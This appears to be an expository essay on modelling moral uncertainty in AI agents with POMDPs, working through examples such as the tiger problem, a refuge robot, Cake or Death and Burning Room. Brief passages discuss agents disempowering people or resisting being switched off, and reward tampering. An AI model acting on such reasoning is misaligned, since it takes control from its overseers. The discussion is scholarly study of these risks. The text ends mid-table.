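# Representing moral uncertainty and moral learning in AI decision models

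## Moral uncertainty and decisions made in steps

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what makes actions right or outcomes good, as opposed to uncertainty about ordinary facts. An artificial agent that acts on people's behalf can face it just as a person can. Such an agent usually makes a series of decisions, and its early choices affect the later ones, so researchers have tried to include moral uncertainty in the mathematical models they already use for planning in steps.

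A doctor's patient refuses an amputation. The doctor knows that he will live another twenty years with the operation and die within the week without it, and that he understands this. She does not know whether the benefit to him could justify overriding his refusal. No medical test can resolve her uncertainty, because she already has every fact that a test could supply. Her uncertainty would be factual if she were sure that a refusal settles the matter, but the patient were feverish and mumbling and she could not make out whether he had refused.

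Her dilemma reflects a familiar division between moral theories. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness or well-being overall, so a utilitarian might lie to save a life. Deontology judges an act, roughly, by whether it follows certain duties or rules, such as a rule against lying or against operating without consent. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021), a deontologist might tell the truth even if someone dies as a result.

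A credence is a degree of belief in a hypothesis, given as a probability. The doctor might have a credence of 0.6 that refusals always bind her and 0.4 that a large enough benefit outweighs them. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the word "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for an option, according to a given theory. Some theories measure choiceworthiness in numbers, while others only rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues use precise credences for convenience and think that imprecise ones would work as well.

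The standard way to choose under factual uncertainty is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A physician has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each average zero and drug A averages 90. She therefore ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best of the three.

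MacAskill and colleagues describe a moral version of the case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring the human to a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100, while splitting it equally would bring each to 49. Susan knows this, but she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, but giving all of it to either patient risks a grave wrong. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that anything except splitting would be morally reckless.

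Some philosophers reject the parallel. Weatherson (2002), in his review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, argued that a good person visits a sick friend because she cares about the friend. She need not also want to do the right thing "whatever it turns out to be", and without that general desire she has no reason to hedge between moral views. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her evidence about the facts, not on her doubts about the principles. That may be right about human motives, but it offers little to a designer who must build an agent without knowing which principles are true.

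### From single choices to sequences

Theologians were already debating how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Sustained modern work followed Ted Lockhart's 2000 book, whose main principle, in Weatherson's summary, was to do what one is most confident is permissible. William MacAskill's 2014 thesis and the later joint book examined how to combine theories that differ in how strongly they favour their options. In computer science, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, as quoted in LessWrong's *value learning*, that designers give an agent many possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes), each with a probability,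 instead of a single function at the start. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) explained that coding values directly is very hard and mistakes could do great damage, so an agent might instead learn values during development, as children do. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) then treated the correct moral standard as a hidden fact in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Few took up this approach. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) listed two papers that used POMDPs and thirteen that gave the agent several separate objectives, though its keyword search was not exhaustive and its references omit the 2016 paper.

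Philosophers have mostly studied single choices. In the framework of MacAskill and colleagues, a person picks one option from a set. An option can be a whole plan of action, so the framework allows for sequences, and a few writers have dealt with them directly. Lockhart amended his principle to cover courses of action. Johan Gustafsson had defended the rule of following one's most credible theory, but he gave it up in 2022 because, over several choices, it can recommend a sequence that is worse in expectation than some alternative according to every theory in which the person has any credence. Ecoffet and Lehman observe that proposals in moral philosophy typically leave out the order of decisions, even though an agent's actions shape the moral situations it meets later. The doctor who operates today despite the man's refusal may find next month that her other patients have stopped telling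 her about their symptoms. She could instead wait a day and talk to him, which is worth doing largely because she will have another choice to make afterwards.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot that has to find its way around an office building. This example can illustrate the five parts of an MDP.

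- The states, S, are the situations that can arise. For the robot they are its possible positions.
- The actions, A, are the things the agent can do, such as moving forward or turning.
- The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The robot sometimes stays put when it tries to move, or goes too far.
- The reward function, R(s, a), gives a number to each action in each state: perhaps +10 for entering the right office and −1 for every move.
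- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent.

The name "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action, however the agent came to be there. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The optimal policy has the highest expected value of

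R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps this sum finite when the process has no end. One can also read it as a chance of 1 − γ that the process stops after any given step. The choice of γ matters ethically because a low γ gives future outcomes much less weight than present ones. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that different moral theories may call for different discounting.

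### Hidden states and beliefs

An MDP leaves room for any amount of doubt about what an action will do, but none about the present state. That is too much to assume of a robot in a building where the fourth floor looks like the seventh. A POMDP keeps the five parts of the MDP, hides the state from the agent, and adds two more parts:

- The observations, Ω, are the signals that the agent can receive, such as the sight of a corner or a junction.
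- The observation model, O(o | s′, a), gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to the hidden state s′. The robot sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner.

Rewards still depend on the true state, so an agent may earn a reward without being able to tell how large it was.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, b, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Its policy now picks an action for each belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent has to account for how uncertain it is about the state. Tracking only the most probable state would be simpler, but the agent could not then tell when to stop and read a sign. They also note that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state, so the agent need not store the history as well.

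Beliefs change by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the rule is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The new probability of the hypothesis is the old one, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made the evidence and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. In a POMDP the state may also change between one observation and the next, so the update includes a prediction:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)] / P(o | b, a).

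The sum in brackets is the probability of being in s′ after the action and before the observation. The observation model then raises or lowers that probability according to how well s′ explains what the agent observed, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work with a small example, the tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Suppose that it starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, and then hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction is still 0.5, and the new belief is

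0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the same calculation starting from 0.85 gives 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief goes back to 0.5.

### Acting in order to find out

In the tiger problem, opening the correct door gives a reward of +10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. If the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening. An agent that acted on the most probable state would open it anyway. When only one step remains, opening a door has a higher expected reward than listening only if the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the other door is above 0.90. At 0.97, the expected reward of opening is about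 +6.7.

With three steps and a starting belief of 0.5, the agent can expect −45 if it opens a door at once. It could instead listen twice, open the opposite door if both sounds came from the same side, and otherwise listen again. Listening never earns a reward, and the first two listens subtract 2. Both are correct with probability 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.0225, so opening a door contributes 7.225 − 2.25 = 4.975 to the expected value. The sounds disagree with probability 0.255, in which case the third listen subtracts 1, which reduces the expected value by 0.255. The whole plan is therefore worth −2 + 4.975 − 0.255 = 2.72.

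With only two steps, the information from the first listen would have had no value. One sound moves the agent's belief that the tiger is behind a given door to 0.85 or 0.15. Neither is extreme enough to justify opening a door, so the agent would do the same thing next whatever it heard. In this model, information has value only when it could change a later choice. Over an unlimited run with discounting, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. A less accurate source requires more listening, and if listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the required lead is five.

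The value of a policy already includes what the agent will do after each possible observation, so an action that leads to better-informed choices scores higher without an added bonus for curiosity. A POMDP also has no separate class of information-gathering actions. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns it was in a dead end by driving into a wall.

The expected reward of an action under a belief, Σₛ b(s)R(s, a), seems to reward the agent for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues reply that a belief computed from correct transition and observation models matches the true probabilities, so the expected reward is genuine. This depends on the models being correct, which is easier to check for a microphone than for a source of moral advice. Computation is also a problem. Abel and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can find the optimal solution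 to every infinite-horizon POMDP, and that finite-horizon ones are solvable in principle but intractable in practice, so a realistic agent would have to approximate.

Moral evidence can have the same kind of value as the sound behind the door. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she will think about human and chimpanzee welfare after long reflection. Intuitively, she should buy the letter, revise her credences and then treat her patients. Yet on either moral view the purchase is a small mistake. She should keep the $5 and give the whole vial to the human if only human welfare counts, or to the chimpanzee if both count equally. Similarly, anyone who knew where the tiger was would open the other door without listening first.

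## What a moral hypothesis is

Susan's two views about chimpanzee welfare are easy to put into a model because they differ in a single number. Most moral views are harder to write down. A moral hypothesis is a candidate answer to what makes actions right or outcomes good, precise enough for a model to use. "Honesty matters" does not qualify until someone specifies what it implies for each option the agent might face. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) defines a moral theory as a function that gives every available action a number, its choiceworthiness. Each theory has a credence strictly between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. A hypothesis can take other forms, and the choice of form limits what an agent can believe about ethics.

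### One case in four forms

A man comes to the front desk of a women's refuge and asks whether his former wife is staying there. She is. The robot at the desk can lie, refuse to answer or tell him the truth. Suppose the chance that he attacks her is zero if the robot lies, 30 per cent if it refuses and 80 per cent if it tells the truth. The table shows the case in four forms, with expected scores for the forms that use them.

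| Form of the hypothesis | Lie | Refuse | Tell the truth | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function: −100 for an attack, −5 for a lie | −5 | −30 | −80 | Lie |
| Open weight: −100 for an attack, −w for a lie | −w | −30 | −80 | Lie if w is below 30, refuse if it is above |
| Duty: do not lie | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Refuse or tell the truth |
| Bare ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Lie |

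A complete utility function scores whole histories of the world, including histories that have nothing to do with the refuge. Armstrong, whose hypotheses take this form, notes that designers need not write out each function if the agent can estimate their weighted sum. Even a complete function leaves out the reasons for its scores. MacAskill and colleagues describe two versions of utilitarianism that agree about every choice. Nobody has rights in the first version, while in the second people have a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved. A model that stores only the scores treats these as one hypothesis, even though an argument about human dignity might support only one of them.

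If the weight is left open, the designers fix the shape of the function and treat each value of w as a hypothesis. This makes learning easy. For example, a reliable ruling that the robot should have refused would show that w is at least 30. But no value of w expresses the view that a lie is harmless when the listener has no right to the answer, or the view that nothing can justify a lie. With w = 1,000, the robot would refuse to answer the man, but if forty women faced the same danger, refusing would score −1,200 and the robot would lie.

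A duty divides the options into permitted and forbidden without scoring them. Under "do not lie", the robot may refuse or tell the truth, although the truth is much more likely to get the woman hurt. MacAskill and colleagues consider several ways to represent the view that lying is always wrong. One is to give lying a score of minus infinity, but then one lie would be as bad as a thousand, and any credence in the view, however small, would outweigh everything else in an average. Another is to give each option two scores and use the second only to break ties in the first. Lying would score (−1, 0), refusing (0, −30) and telling the truth (0, −80), so the robot would refuse. This method would make the robot extremely cautious. An evasive answer with a 0.1 per cent chance of counting as a lie would have a first score of −0.001, so the robot would refuse instead, however many people the answer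 would protect. Some formal models represent duties directly instead of converting them to scores.

A ranking leaves out how much better one option is than another, which matters as soon as there is risk. Suppose the robot could also toss a coin to choose between the lie and the truth. If refusing scores −30 and the other two options score −5 and −80, the coin toss averages −42.5 and is worse than refusing. If refusing scores −70 instead, the ranking of the three options is the same, but the coin toss is now better than refusing. A POMDP maximises an expected total, so its designers would have to supply numbers that the ranking does not contain.

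### What the probability measures

Suppose the robot's model gives 0.6 to the hypothesis that protective lies are right and 0.4 to the hypothesis that lying is never right. The 0.6 might represent uncertainty about moral truth, or about what one person, such as the director of the refuge, wants. It might also be the share of a population that holds the view, if 600 of 1,000 people surveyed approve of protective lies. Szabo and Modgil mostly treat credences as shares, though they note that a credence can also represent one individual's confidence.

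Now the director says that the robot must never lie. If the 0.6 is a probability about what she wants, her statement almost settles the matter. Assuming she states her wishes correctly 95 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the 0.6 to 0.03 / 0.41, or about 0.07. If the 0.6 is a probability about what is right, her statement is weaker evidence, because she could be wrong. Perhaps she would say this with probability 0.7 if lying is never right and 0.4 if protective lies are right. The 0.6 then falls to 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46. If the 0.6 is a share of the people surveyed and she was not one of them, she adds one person to the count, and the share becomes 600 / 1,001, which is still about 0.6.

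A survey of the whole population would remove all doubt about the share and leave it near 0.6. What that share implies about moral truth depends on how likely people's opinions are to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, if each votes independently and is right more often than not. Suppose that each of the 1,000 people independently had a 51 per cent chance of being right. A split of 600 to 400 would multiply the odds on the majority view by (0.51/0.49)²⁰⁰, or about 3,000. A robot that began with even odds should then be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the majority view, rather than 60 per cent sure.

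Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also requires a fact for the voters to be right about, so it is poorly suited to anyone who turned to voting because they doubted that moral facts exist. Steingrüber and Baum do think disagreement among reasonable people is a good reason for uncertainty. A 60 per cent share can therefore be a reason for doubt even if it is the wrong measure of how much doubt to have.

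Szabo and Modgil's main example shows how easily the different meanings of a credence can be confused. A small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin, which many diabetics may need if a military blockade continues. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Because its processor is too slow to predict the blockade reliably, Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when the robot evaluates the insulin room. After rescaling, the credence is 0.13. This number no longer represents the share of the population that accepts utilitarianism, and the processor's speed is not evidence against the theory. The robot is uncertain about the blockade, and it could express that uncertainty as a less confident forecast.

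Szabo and Modgil prove that, with this adjustment, the robot may choose one room even when every theory favours the other. In their example, one theory scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, and a second theory scores them 4 and 3. The robot's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 when it evaluates the insulin room, but 0.13 and 0.87 when it evaluates the patient's room. The weighted averages are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot goes to the patient. This could not happen if the robot used the same credences for every action. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they do not think it is necessarily a fault.

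### Credences without moral facts

A moral realist holds that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, a credence in a theory can simply be the probability that the theory is true. Armstrong takes no such stance, and writes C(u) for the claim that u is the "correct" utility function. A moral fact, in this usage, is any fact that the agent's programmers made relevant to its morality. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

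Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w),

where e is its evidence and w ranges over possible worlds. For each world, the agent averages the scores of all the utility functions, weighted by how likely each is to be correct in that world. It then averages over worlds. Armstrong remarks that a realist would probably write P(u) in place of P(C(u) | w), but that an agent could have any motivation at all and ignore the true morality, if there is one.

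The designers of the refuge's robot might make C(u) depend on what the director will say on Monday. The robot's moral uncertainty is then ordinary uncertainty about what she will say. The definition need not always determine whether u is correct, since Armstrong allows P(C(u) | w) to stay between 0 and 1 even after the agent has collected all the morally relevant information. But if "correct" just means what the director says, the robot cannot represent the possibility that she is wrong.

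Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe moral facts. They could try treating a credence that eating meat is wrong as a degree of disapproval. The philosopher Michael Smith objected in 2002 that a person can be very sure that something is slightly wrong, or only half sure that it is terribly wrong. A single degree of disapproval cannot measure both how confident she is and how wrong she thinks the act is.

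Some expressivists reply that her confidence is a belief about what an ideal adviser would approve of. MacAskill and colleagues object that she could know exactly what the adviser would approve of and still wonder whether it was right. The same objection applies to the robot that defers to its director. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, proposes that a credence is the degree to which someone plans to blame people for the act. To be 0.8 confident that eating meat is very wrong is to plan, to degree 0.8, to blame meat-eaters severely. The strength of the plan and the severity of the blame can vary separately, which answers Smith's objection. Beddor also cites an argument by Simon Goldstein that a rational person's degrees of planning obey the laws of probability. If so, an expressivist could use the same numbers as a realist, but would need a separate argument that plans should change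 by Bayes' rule. MacAskill and colleagues object to a similar account because depression can weaken such attitudes without making anyone less sure of right and wrong.

*Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Makins, 2021) does not use probabilities. Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. According to Makins, an expressivist can say that the student is ambivalent because he has strong, closely balanced reasons for two incompatible acts, without having to say that he is unsure which of two statements is true. *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story* (Robinson and Steele, 2022) similarly compares moral uncertainty to a decision with several objectives. An agent built this way might still learn how well each act serves each objective, but it could not learn from any observation which objective is the true one.

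Relativists face a different difficulty, because they can't be unsure which community's morality is right. They can still be unsure what a community's morality requires, and an anthropologist could help with that. LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* discusses two peoples, the Kikuyu and the Mbuti, who disagree about how to treat young women. For a relativist, a practice can be wrong for the Kikuyu or wrong for the Mbuti, but there is no single claim that one people is right to accept and the other is mistaken to deny. Sepielli argues in *How Relativism Got Meta* that relativism is a view within ethics. If so, "follow the local morality" is one more moral hypothesis, and an agent can give it a credence alongside utilitarianism.

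*Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension* argues that moral uncertainty does not fit with confidence in moral realism. It suggests replacing moral uncertainty with more specific ideas, such as uncertainty about what a person would value after ideal reflection, or the idea that her values are under-defined. These two ideas call for different designs. An agent can investigate what reflection would lead someone to value, but if her values are under-defined, there may be no answer to find yet, so somebody has to decide.

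### Hypotheses missing from the list

Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. A hypothesis the designers never thought of effectively has zero probability too, and the agent may become very confident in a wrong hypothesis instead.

Suppose that everyone on the refuge's staff believes that the robot may lie only to people who have no right to the answer. The robot's model contains only two hypotheses, "protective lies are right" and "lying is never right", each with probability 0.5. It assumes that each staff ruling has a 90 per cent chance of matching the correct hypothesis. The staff rule on twenty cases in which a lie would prevent harm. They approve fourteen of the lies and reject the other six because the person asking had a right to the answer. Each approval multiplies the odds on "protective lies are right" by 0.9 / 0.1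 = 9, and each rejection divides them by 9. The final odds on that hypothesis are 9⁸, or about 43 million to one, even though it gets six of the twenty cases wrong.

If the designers had given the staff's real view a credence of only 0.1 per cent and split the rest equally among the other hypotheses, the robot's credence in that view would have ended at about 99.9 per cent. When the view is missing from the list, more rulings of the same kind make the robot surer of its mistake, because updating favours whichever listed hypothesis fits them least badly. The robot also loses its reason to ask, because no single answer could now change what it does.

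MacAskill and colleagues argue against giving zero credence even to moral views they think are false. Zero credence implies certainty that no evidence could change one's mind, but learning that all of one's intellectual peers had accepted the view after long reflection could do so. This is good advice, but it applies only to views that someone has already stated, just as Szabo and Modgil's rule that every credence must be above zero covers only the theories on the list. A richer family of hypotheses, with weights on many features of a situation, would leave fewer gaps but need more rulings and computation. It would have helped here only if "has a right to know" was one of the features.

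Designers can also add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is right". To update its probability, they must decide how likely each ruling would be if it were true. Suppose they treat approval and rejection as equally likely under it and give it a starting probability of 0.05. The twenty rulings raise that probability to about 0.30, and twenty more in the same proportions raise it to about 0.65. The robot now has a warning that its list of hypotheses is inadequate, but the catch-all contains no scores for lying or refusing, so the designers have to add a separate instruction, such as to call a member of staff.

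A simpler safeguard is to check how well the leading hypothesis fits the evidence. If "protective lies are right" were correct, the robot should have seen about eighteen approvals, and the chance of seeing fourteen or fewer would be about 1 per cent. The check can raise a false alarm when the staff are merely careless. Someone must also still think of the missing hypothesis, the right to know, and choose a credence for it after seeing the evidence that suggested it.

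### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Adding hypotheses to the list would not help if every hypothesis of the required form were unacceptable. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that this is true of utility functions. The argument comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy four plausible conditions.

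- Population A is a million people at 100. Raise them all to 101 and add 999 million people at 1 to get population B. Everyone in A gains and the new lives are worth living, so B is no worse than A.
- Population C is a billion people at 2. If B contains enough badly-off people, C is at least as good as B because it is equal.
- Population D is a billion people at 3. Everyone is better off than in C, so D is better than C.
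- A million wonderful lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so A is at least as good as D.

The first three conditions make D better than A, which contradicts the last. A utility function ranks every pair of populations by giving each population a number, so it must violate at least one condition. Eckersley adds that learning from people does not help if the result is still a utility function. Eckersley also thinks the problem should be addressed before very powerful systems exist, because software that helps allocate doctors' time or laboratory tests already trades off the length and quality of different people's lives.

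Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons uncertain, in one of two ways. The first is a partial ordering, in which the agent may treat two outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the four comparisons must then stay open. If the agent accepted the first three, D would have to be better than A, and the fourth condition would be false rather than open. The second is to give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/4. For a cycle of n conditions, the largest must be at least 1/n.

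The bound does not require uncertainty. An agent certain that D is better than A violates the last condition with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, which the bound permits. Some philosophers accept that D is better. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build in such a view while there is so much doubt and no political consensus. This is a reasonable point about current opinion, but it does not follow from the theorem.

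Another response is to compromise, for example by adding total welfare to some multiple of average welfare. Eckersley objects that no fixed multiple makes sense as populations change. A multiple of eight billion gives the total and the average equal influence when there are eight billion people, but with eight trillion people the average contributes only a thousandth as much as the total.

The argument also counts against Armstrong's formula. The weighted sum of many utility functions gives each world a single number, so it ranks every pair of worlds and must violate one of the conditions. An agent can therefore be unsure which moral hypothesis is correct and still have the complete ranking that Eckersley wants to avoid. To avoid such a ranking, it has to use its uncertainty in some way other than averaging. But if it gives each of the four comparisons a probability of 0.75 and always follows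 the more probable side, it will prefer B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D, and could cycle through them repeatedly. Eckersley suggests choosing at random among options that are likely enough to be best, or acting only when one option has a clear lead and otherwise asking for supervision, though the supervisor would face the same four conditions.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. His second conjecture is that agents that are uncertain of their objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception may be large, because people who can switch an agent off threaten almost anything it might turn out to value. Uncertainty about its objectives might therefore not be enough to make the agent leave them in control.

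## The correct moral standard as a hidden state

An agent that averages over moral hypotheses still needs a way to find out which is right. Abel and colleagues treat this like the tiger problem: one moral standard is correct, the agent cannot see which, and some of its actions produce evidence about it. Earlier programs for moral decisions mostly followed rules their designers supplied. One of them, MedEthEx, learned from solved medical dilemmas which duties outweigh which. But it needed the list of duties first and, unlike an agent in a POMDP, did not learn while acting.

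### A state with two parts

A state in this model is a pair (w, u), where w contains ordinary facts, such as whether a room is on fire, and u is the true ethical utility function, which scores each action given those facts. The agent may see some of w, but it never sees u. The pair fits into a POMDP as follows.

- Transitions: actions can change w but not u. The probability of moving from (w, u) to (w′, u) is T(w′ | w, a), and the probability of moving to a pair with a different u is zero.
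- Rewards: R((w, u), a) = u(w, a), so the reward for an action is whatever the true standard gives it.
- Observations: O(o | w′, u, a) can depend on both parts. Smoke is evidence about w, and an adviser's answer to a moral question is evidence about u.
- Beliefs: b(w, u) gives a probability to every pair, so a single distribution covers factual and moral uncertainty together.

If the agent can see w and gives probability p to u₁ and 1 − p to u₂, the expected reward of an action is p × u₁(w, a) + (1 − p) × u₂(w, a). This resembles the weighted sum in Armstrong's formula, but R never changes. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent only revises its estimate of what R will return. Abel and colleagues conclude that the agent cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information, as it could in Armstrong's earlier version.

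The hidden state also ties the agent's predictions about advice to its moral beliefs. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that a perfectly reliable adviser will call a lie wrong, it must already be 90 per cent sure that the lie is wrong.

With Abel and colleagues' approach, the designers no longer have to choose the correct moral standard, but they still have to write down the candidates and specify how each would affect what the agent observes. A standard they leave out has a probability of zero, as in the refuge. Abel and colleagues' claim that the approach removes the need to give the agent specific moral norms in advance is therefore only partly true.

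### Cake or Death

Armstrong devised the first test problem, and Abel and colleagues turned it into a POMDP. An agent does not know whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The three states are "cake" (baking is right), "death" (killing is right) and "end". The agent can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is right.

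Baking or killing leads to the end state and produces an empty observation. Asking leaves the state unchanged, and the companion always gives the correct answer. The agent earns 1 for baking in the cake state, 3 for killing in the death state and 0 for anything else.

| Policy | Value if baking is right | Value if killing is right | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
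| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the companion answers "cake", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the cake state from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1, and the agent bakes. If the answer is "death", it kills. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is 0.5 more than killing immediately. The gain comes entirely from the cake state, where an agent that had not asked would have killed three people for no reward. Asking also delays the reward by a step, so with a discount factor γ it is worth 2γ, which is more than killing immediately only if γ is above 0.75.

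Abel and colleagues call this behaviour sensible. But an agent that could not ask would kill whenever its credence that killing is right was above 25 per cent, because the model does not penalise wrongful killing. Killing three people when baking was right earns 0, the same as baking a cake when killing was right.

Suppose that killing in the cake state earns −L instead. At even odds, killing at once is then worth

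0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × L = 1.5 − L/2,

while baking is still worth 0.5. The two are equal when L is 2, and baking is better for any larger penalty. With L = 10, killing at once is worth −3.5. The penalty also makes the companion's answer more valuable. The advantage of asking over the best unasked action grows from 0.5 at L = 0 to 1.5 at L = 2. It stays at 1.5 after that, because an agent that would otherwise bake no longer risks the penalty.

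An agent that cannot ask kills if its credence that killing is right is above (1 + L) / (4 + L). That threshold is 50 per cent when L is 2 and 97 per cent when L is 96. The designers choose L, so how sure the agent must be before it kills depends on how bad they think wrongful killing is. Asking is worth 2 whatever L is, but only because the companion is never wrong. The penalty would not change the fact that killing three people really is the right thing to do in the death state, a feature of the example that *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) calls "very odd".

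The agent must not observe its rewards, because they would reveal which standard is correct. Suppose it faces the original choice ten times, with the same hidden standard throughout and nobody to ask, and can see its rewards. It could then work out the correct standard from its first reward, whichever action it took. The expected total reward would be 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5 if it baked first and 1.5 + 9 × 2 = 19.5 if it killed first. The agent would therefore start by killing three people, and learn from the reward whether killing is right. If it cannot see its rewards, it learns nothing about the standard from either action.

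Modelling the reward as hidden is also realistic, because no instrument measures moral value. A companion's smile or a user's approval is an observation that the agent has to interpret, not the reward itself. Abel and colleagues use a similar distinction to answer Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner would tamper with its reward signal. They reply that his argument applies to agents that try to maximise the reward they observe. Their agent knows the reward function R and tries to make its true value high, so faking the signal would not help it. This reply depends on the agent having a correct model of where its signals come from.

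### Burning Room

Abel and colleagues designed the second problem themselves. A person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route leads through it, and the fire destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire but takes longer, and the object burns with probability 0.05 before the robot gets it out. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the robot or the object, which could be a can of soda or a beloved pet.

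Each state consists of five yes-or-no facts: whether there is a fire, whether the robot is destroyed, whether the object is destroyed, whether the person values the robot more, and whether the object has reached the person. The fourth fact corresponds to u, but it concerns only one person's preference, so her answer can settle it.

The robot's reward for delivering the object is 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. Losing the object subtracts 10. Losing the robot subtracts 20 if the person values the robot more and 5 if she values the object more. Asking subtracts 0.5 and always gets a correct answer. If there is no fire, the robot should take the short route without asking, for a reward of 10. If there is a fire, Abel and colleagues report a value of 5.7 for the long route. For the short route, they report −11 if the person prefers the robot and 6.5 if she prefers the object. They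 conclude that the robot should ask first.

That conclusion does not follow without a probability for the person's preference, and they give none. At even odds and without discounting, asking is worth

−0.5 + 0.5 × 5.7 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 5.6,

slightly less than the 5.7 for simply taking the long route. The answer changes what the robot does only if the person prefers the object, in which case the robot gains 6.5 − 5.7 = 0.8. Half of 0.8 is 0.4, which does not cover the cost of asking.

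Let q be the probability that the person prefers the object. Asking is worth 5.2 + 0.8q and the short route is worth −11 + 17.5q. Asking is better than the long route if q is above 0.625, and better than the short route if q is below about 0.97. Outside that range, the robot should choose a route without asking. Discounting narrows the range, and if γ is below about 0.96, asking is never the best policy.

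The published values also do not all follow from the printed rewards. The 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the 5 per cent chance of losing 10. Including it makes the long route worth 5.2. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which is based on the assumption that the object never arrives if the fire destroys the robot. The 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which is based on the assumption that the object always arrives. The table compares the published values with values recalculated under each assumption, which do not appear in the paper.

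| Values when there is a fire | Person prefers robot | Person prefers object | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published: long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Published: short route | −11 | 6.5 | −2.25 |
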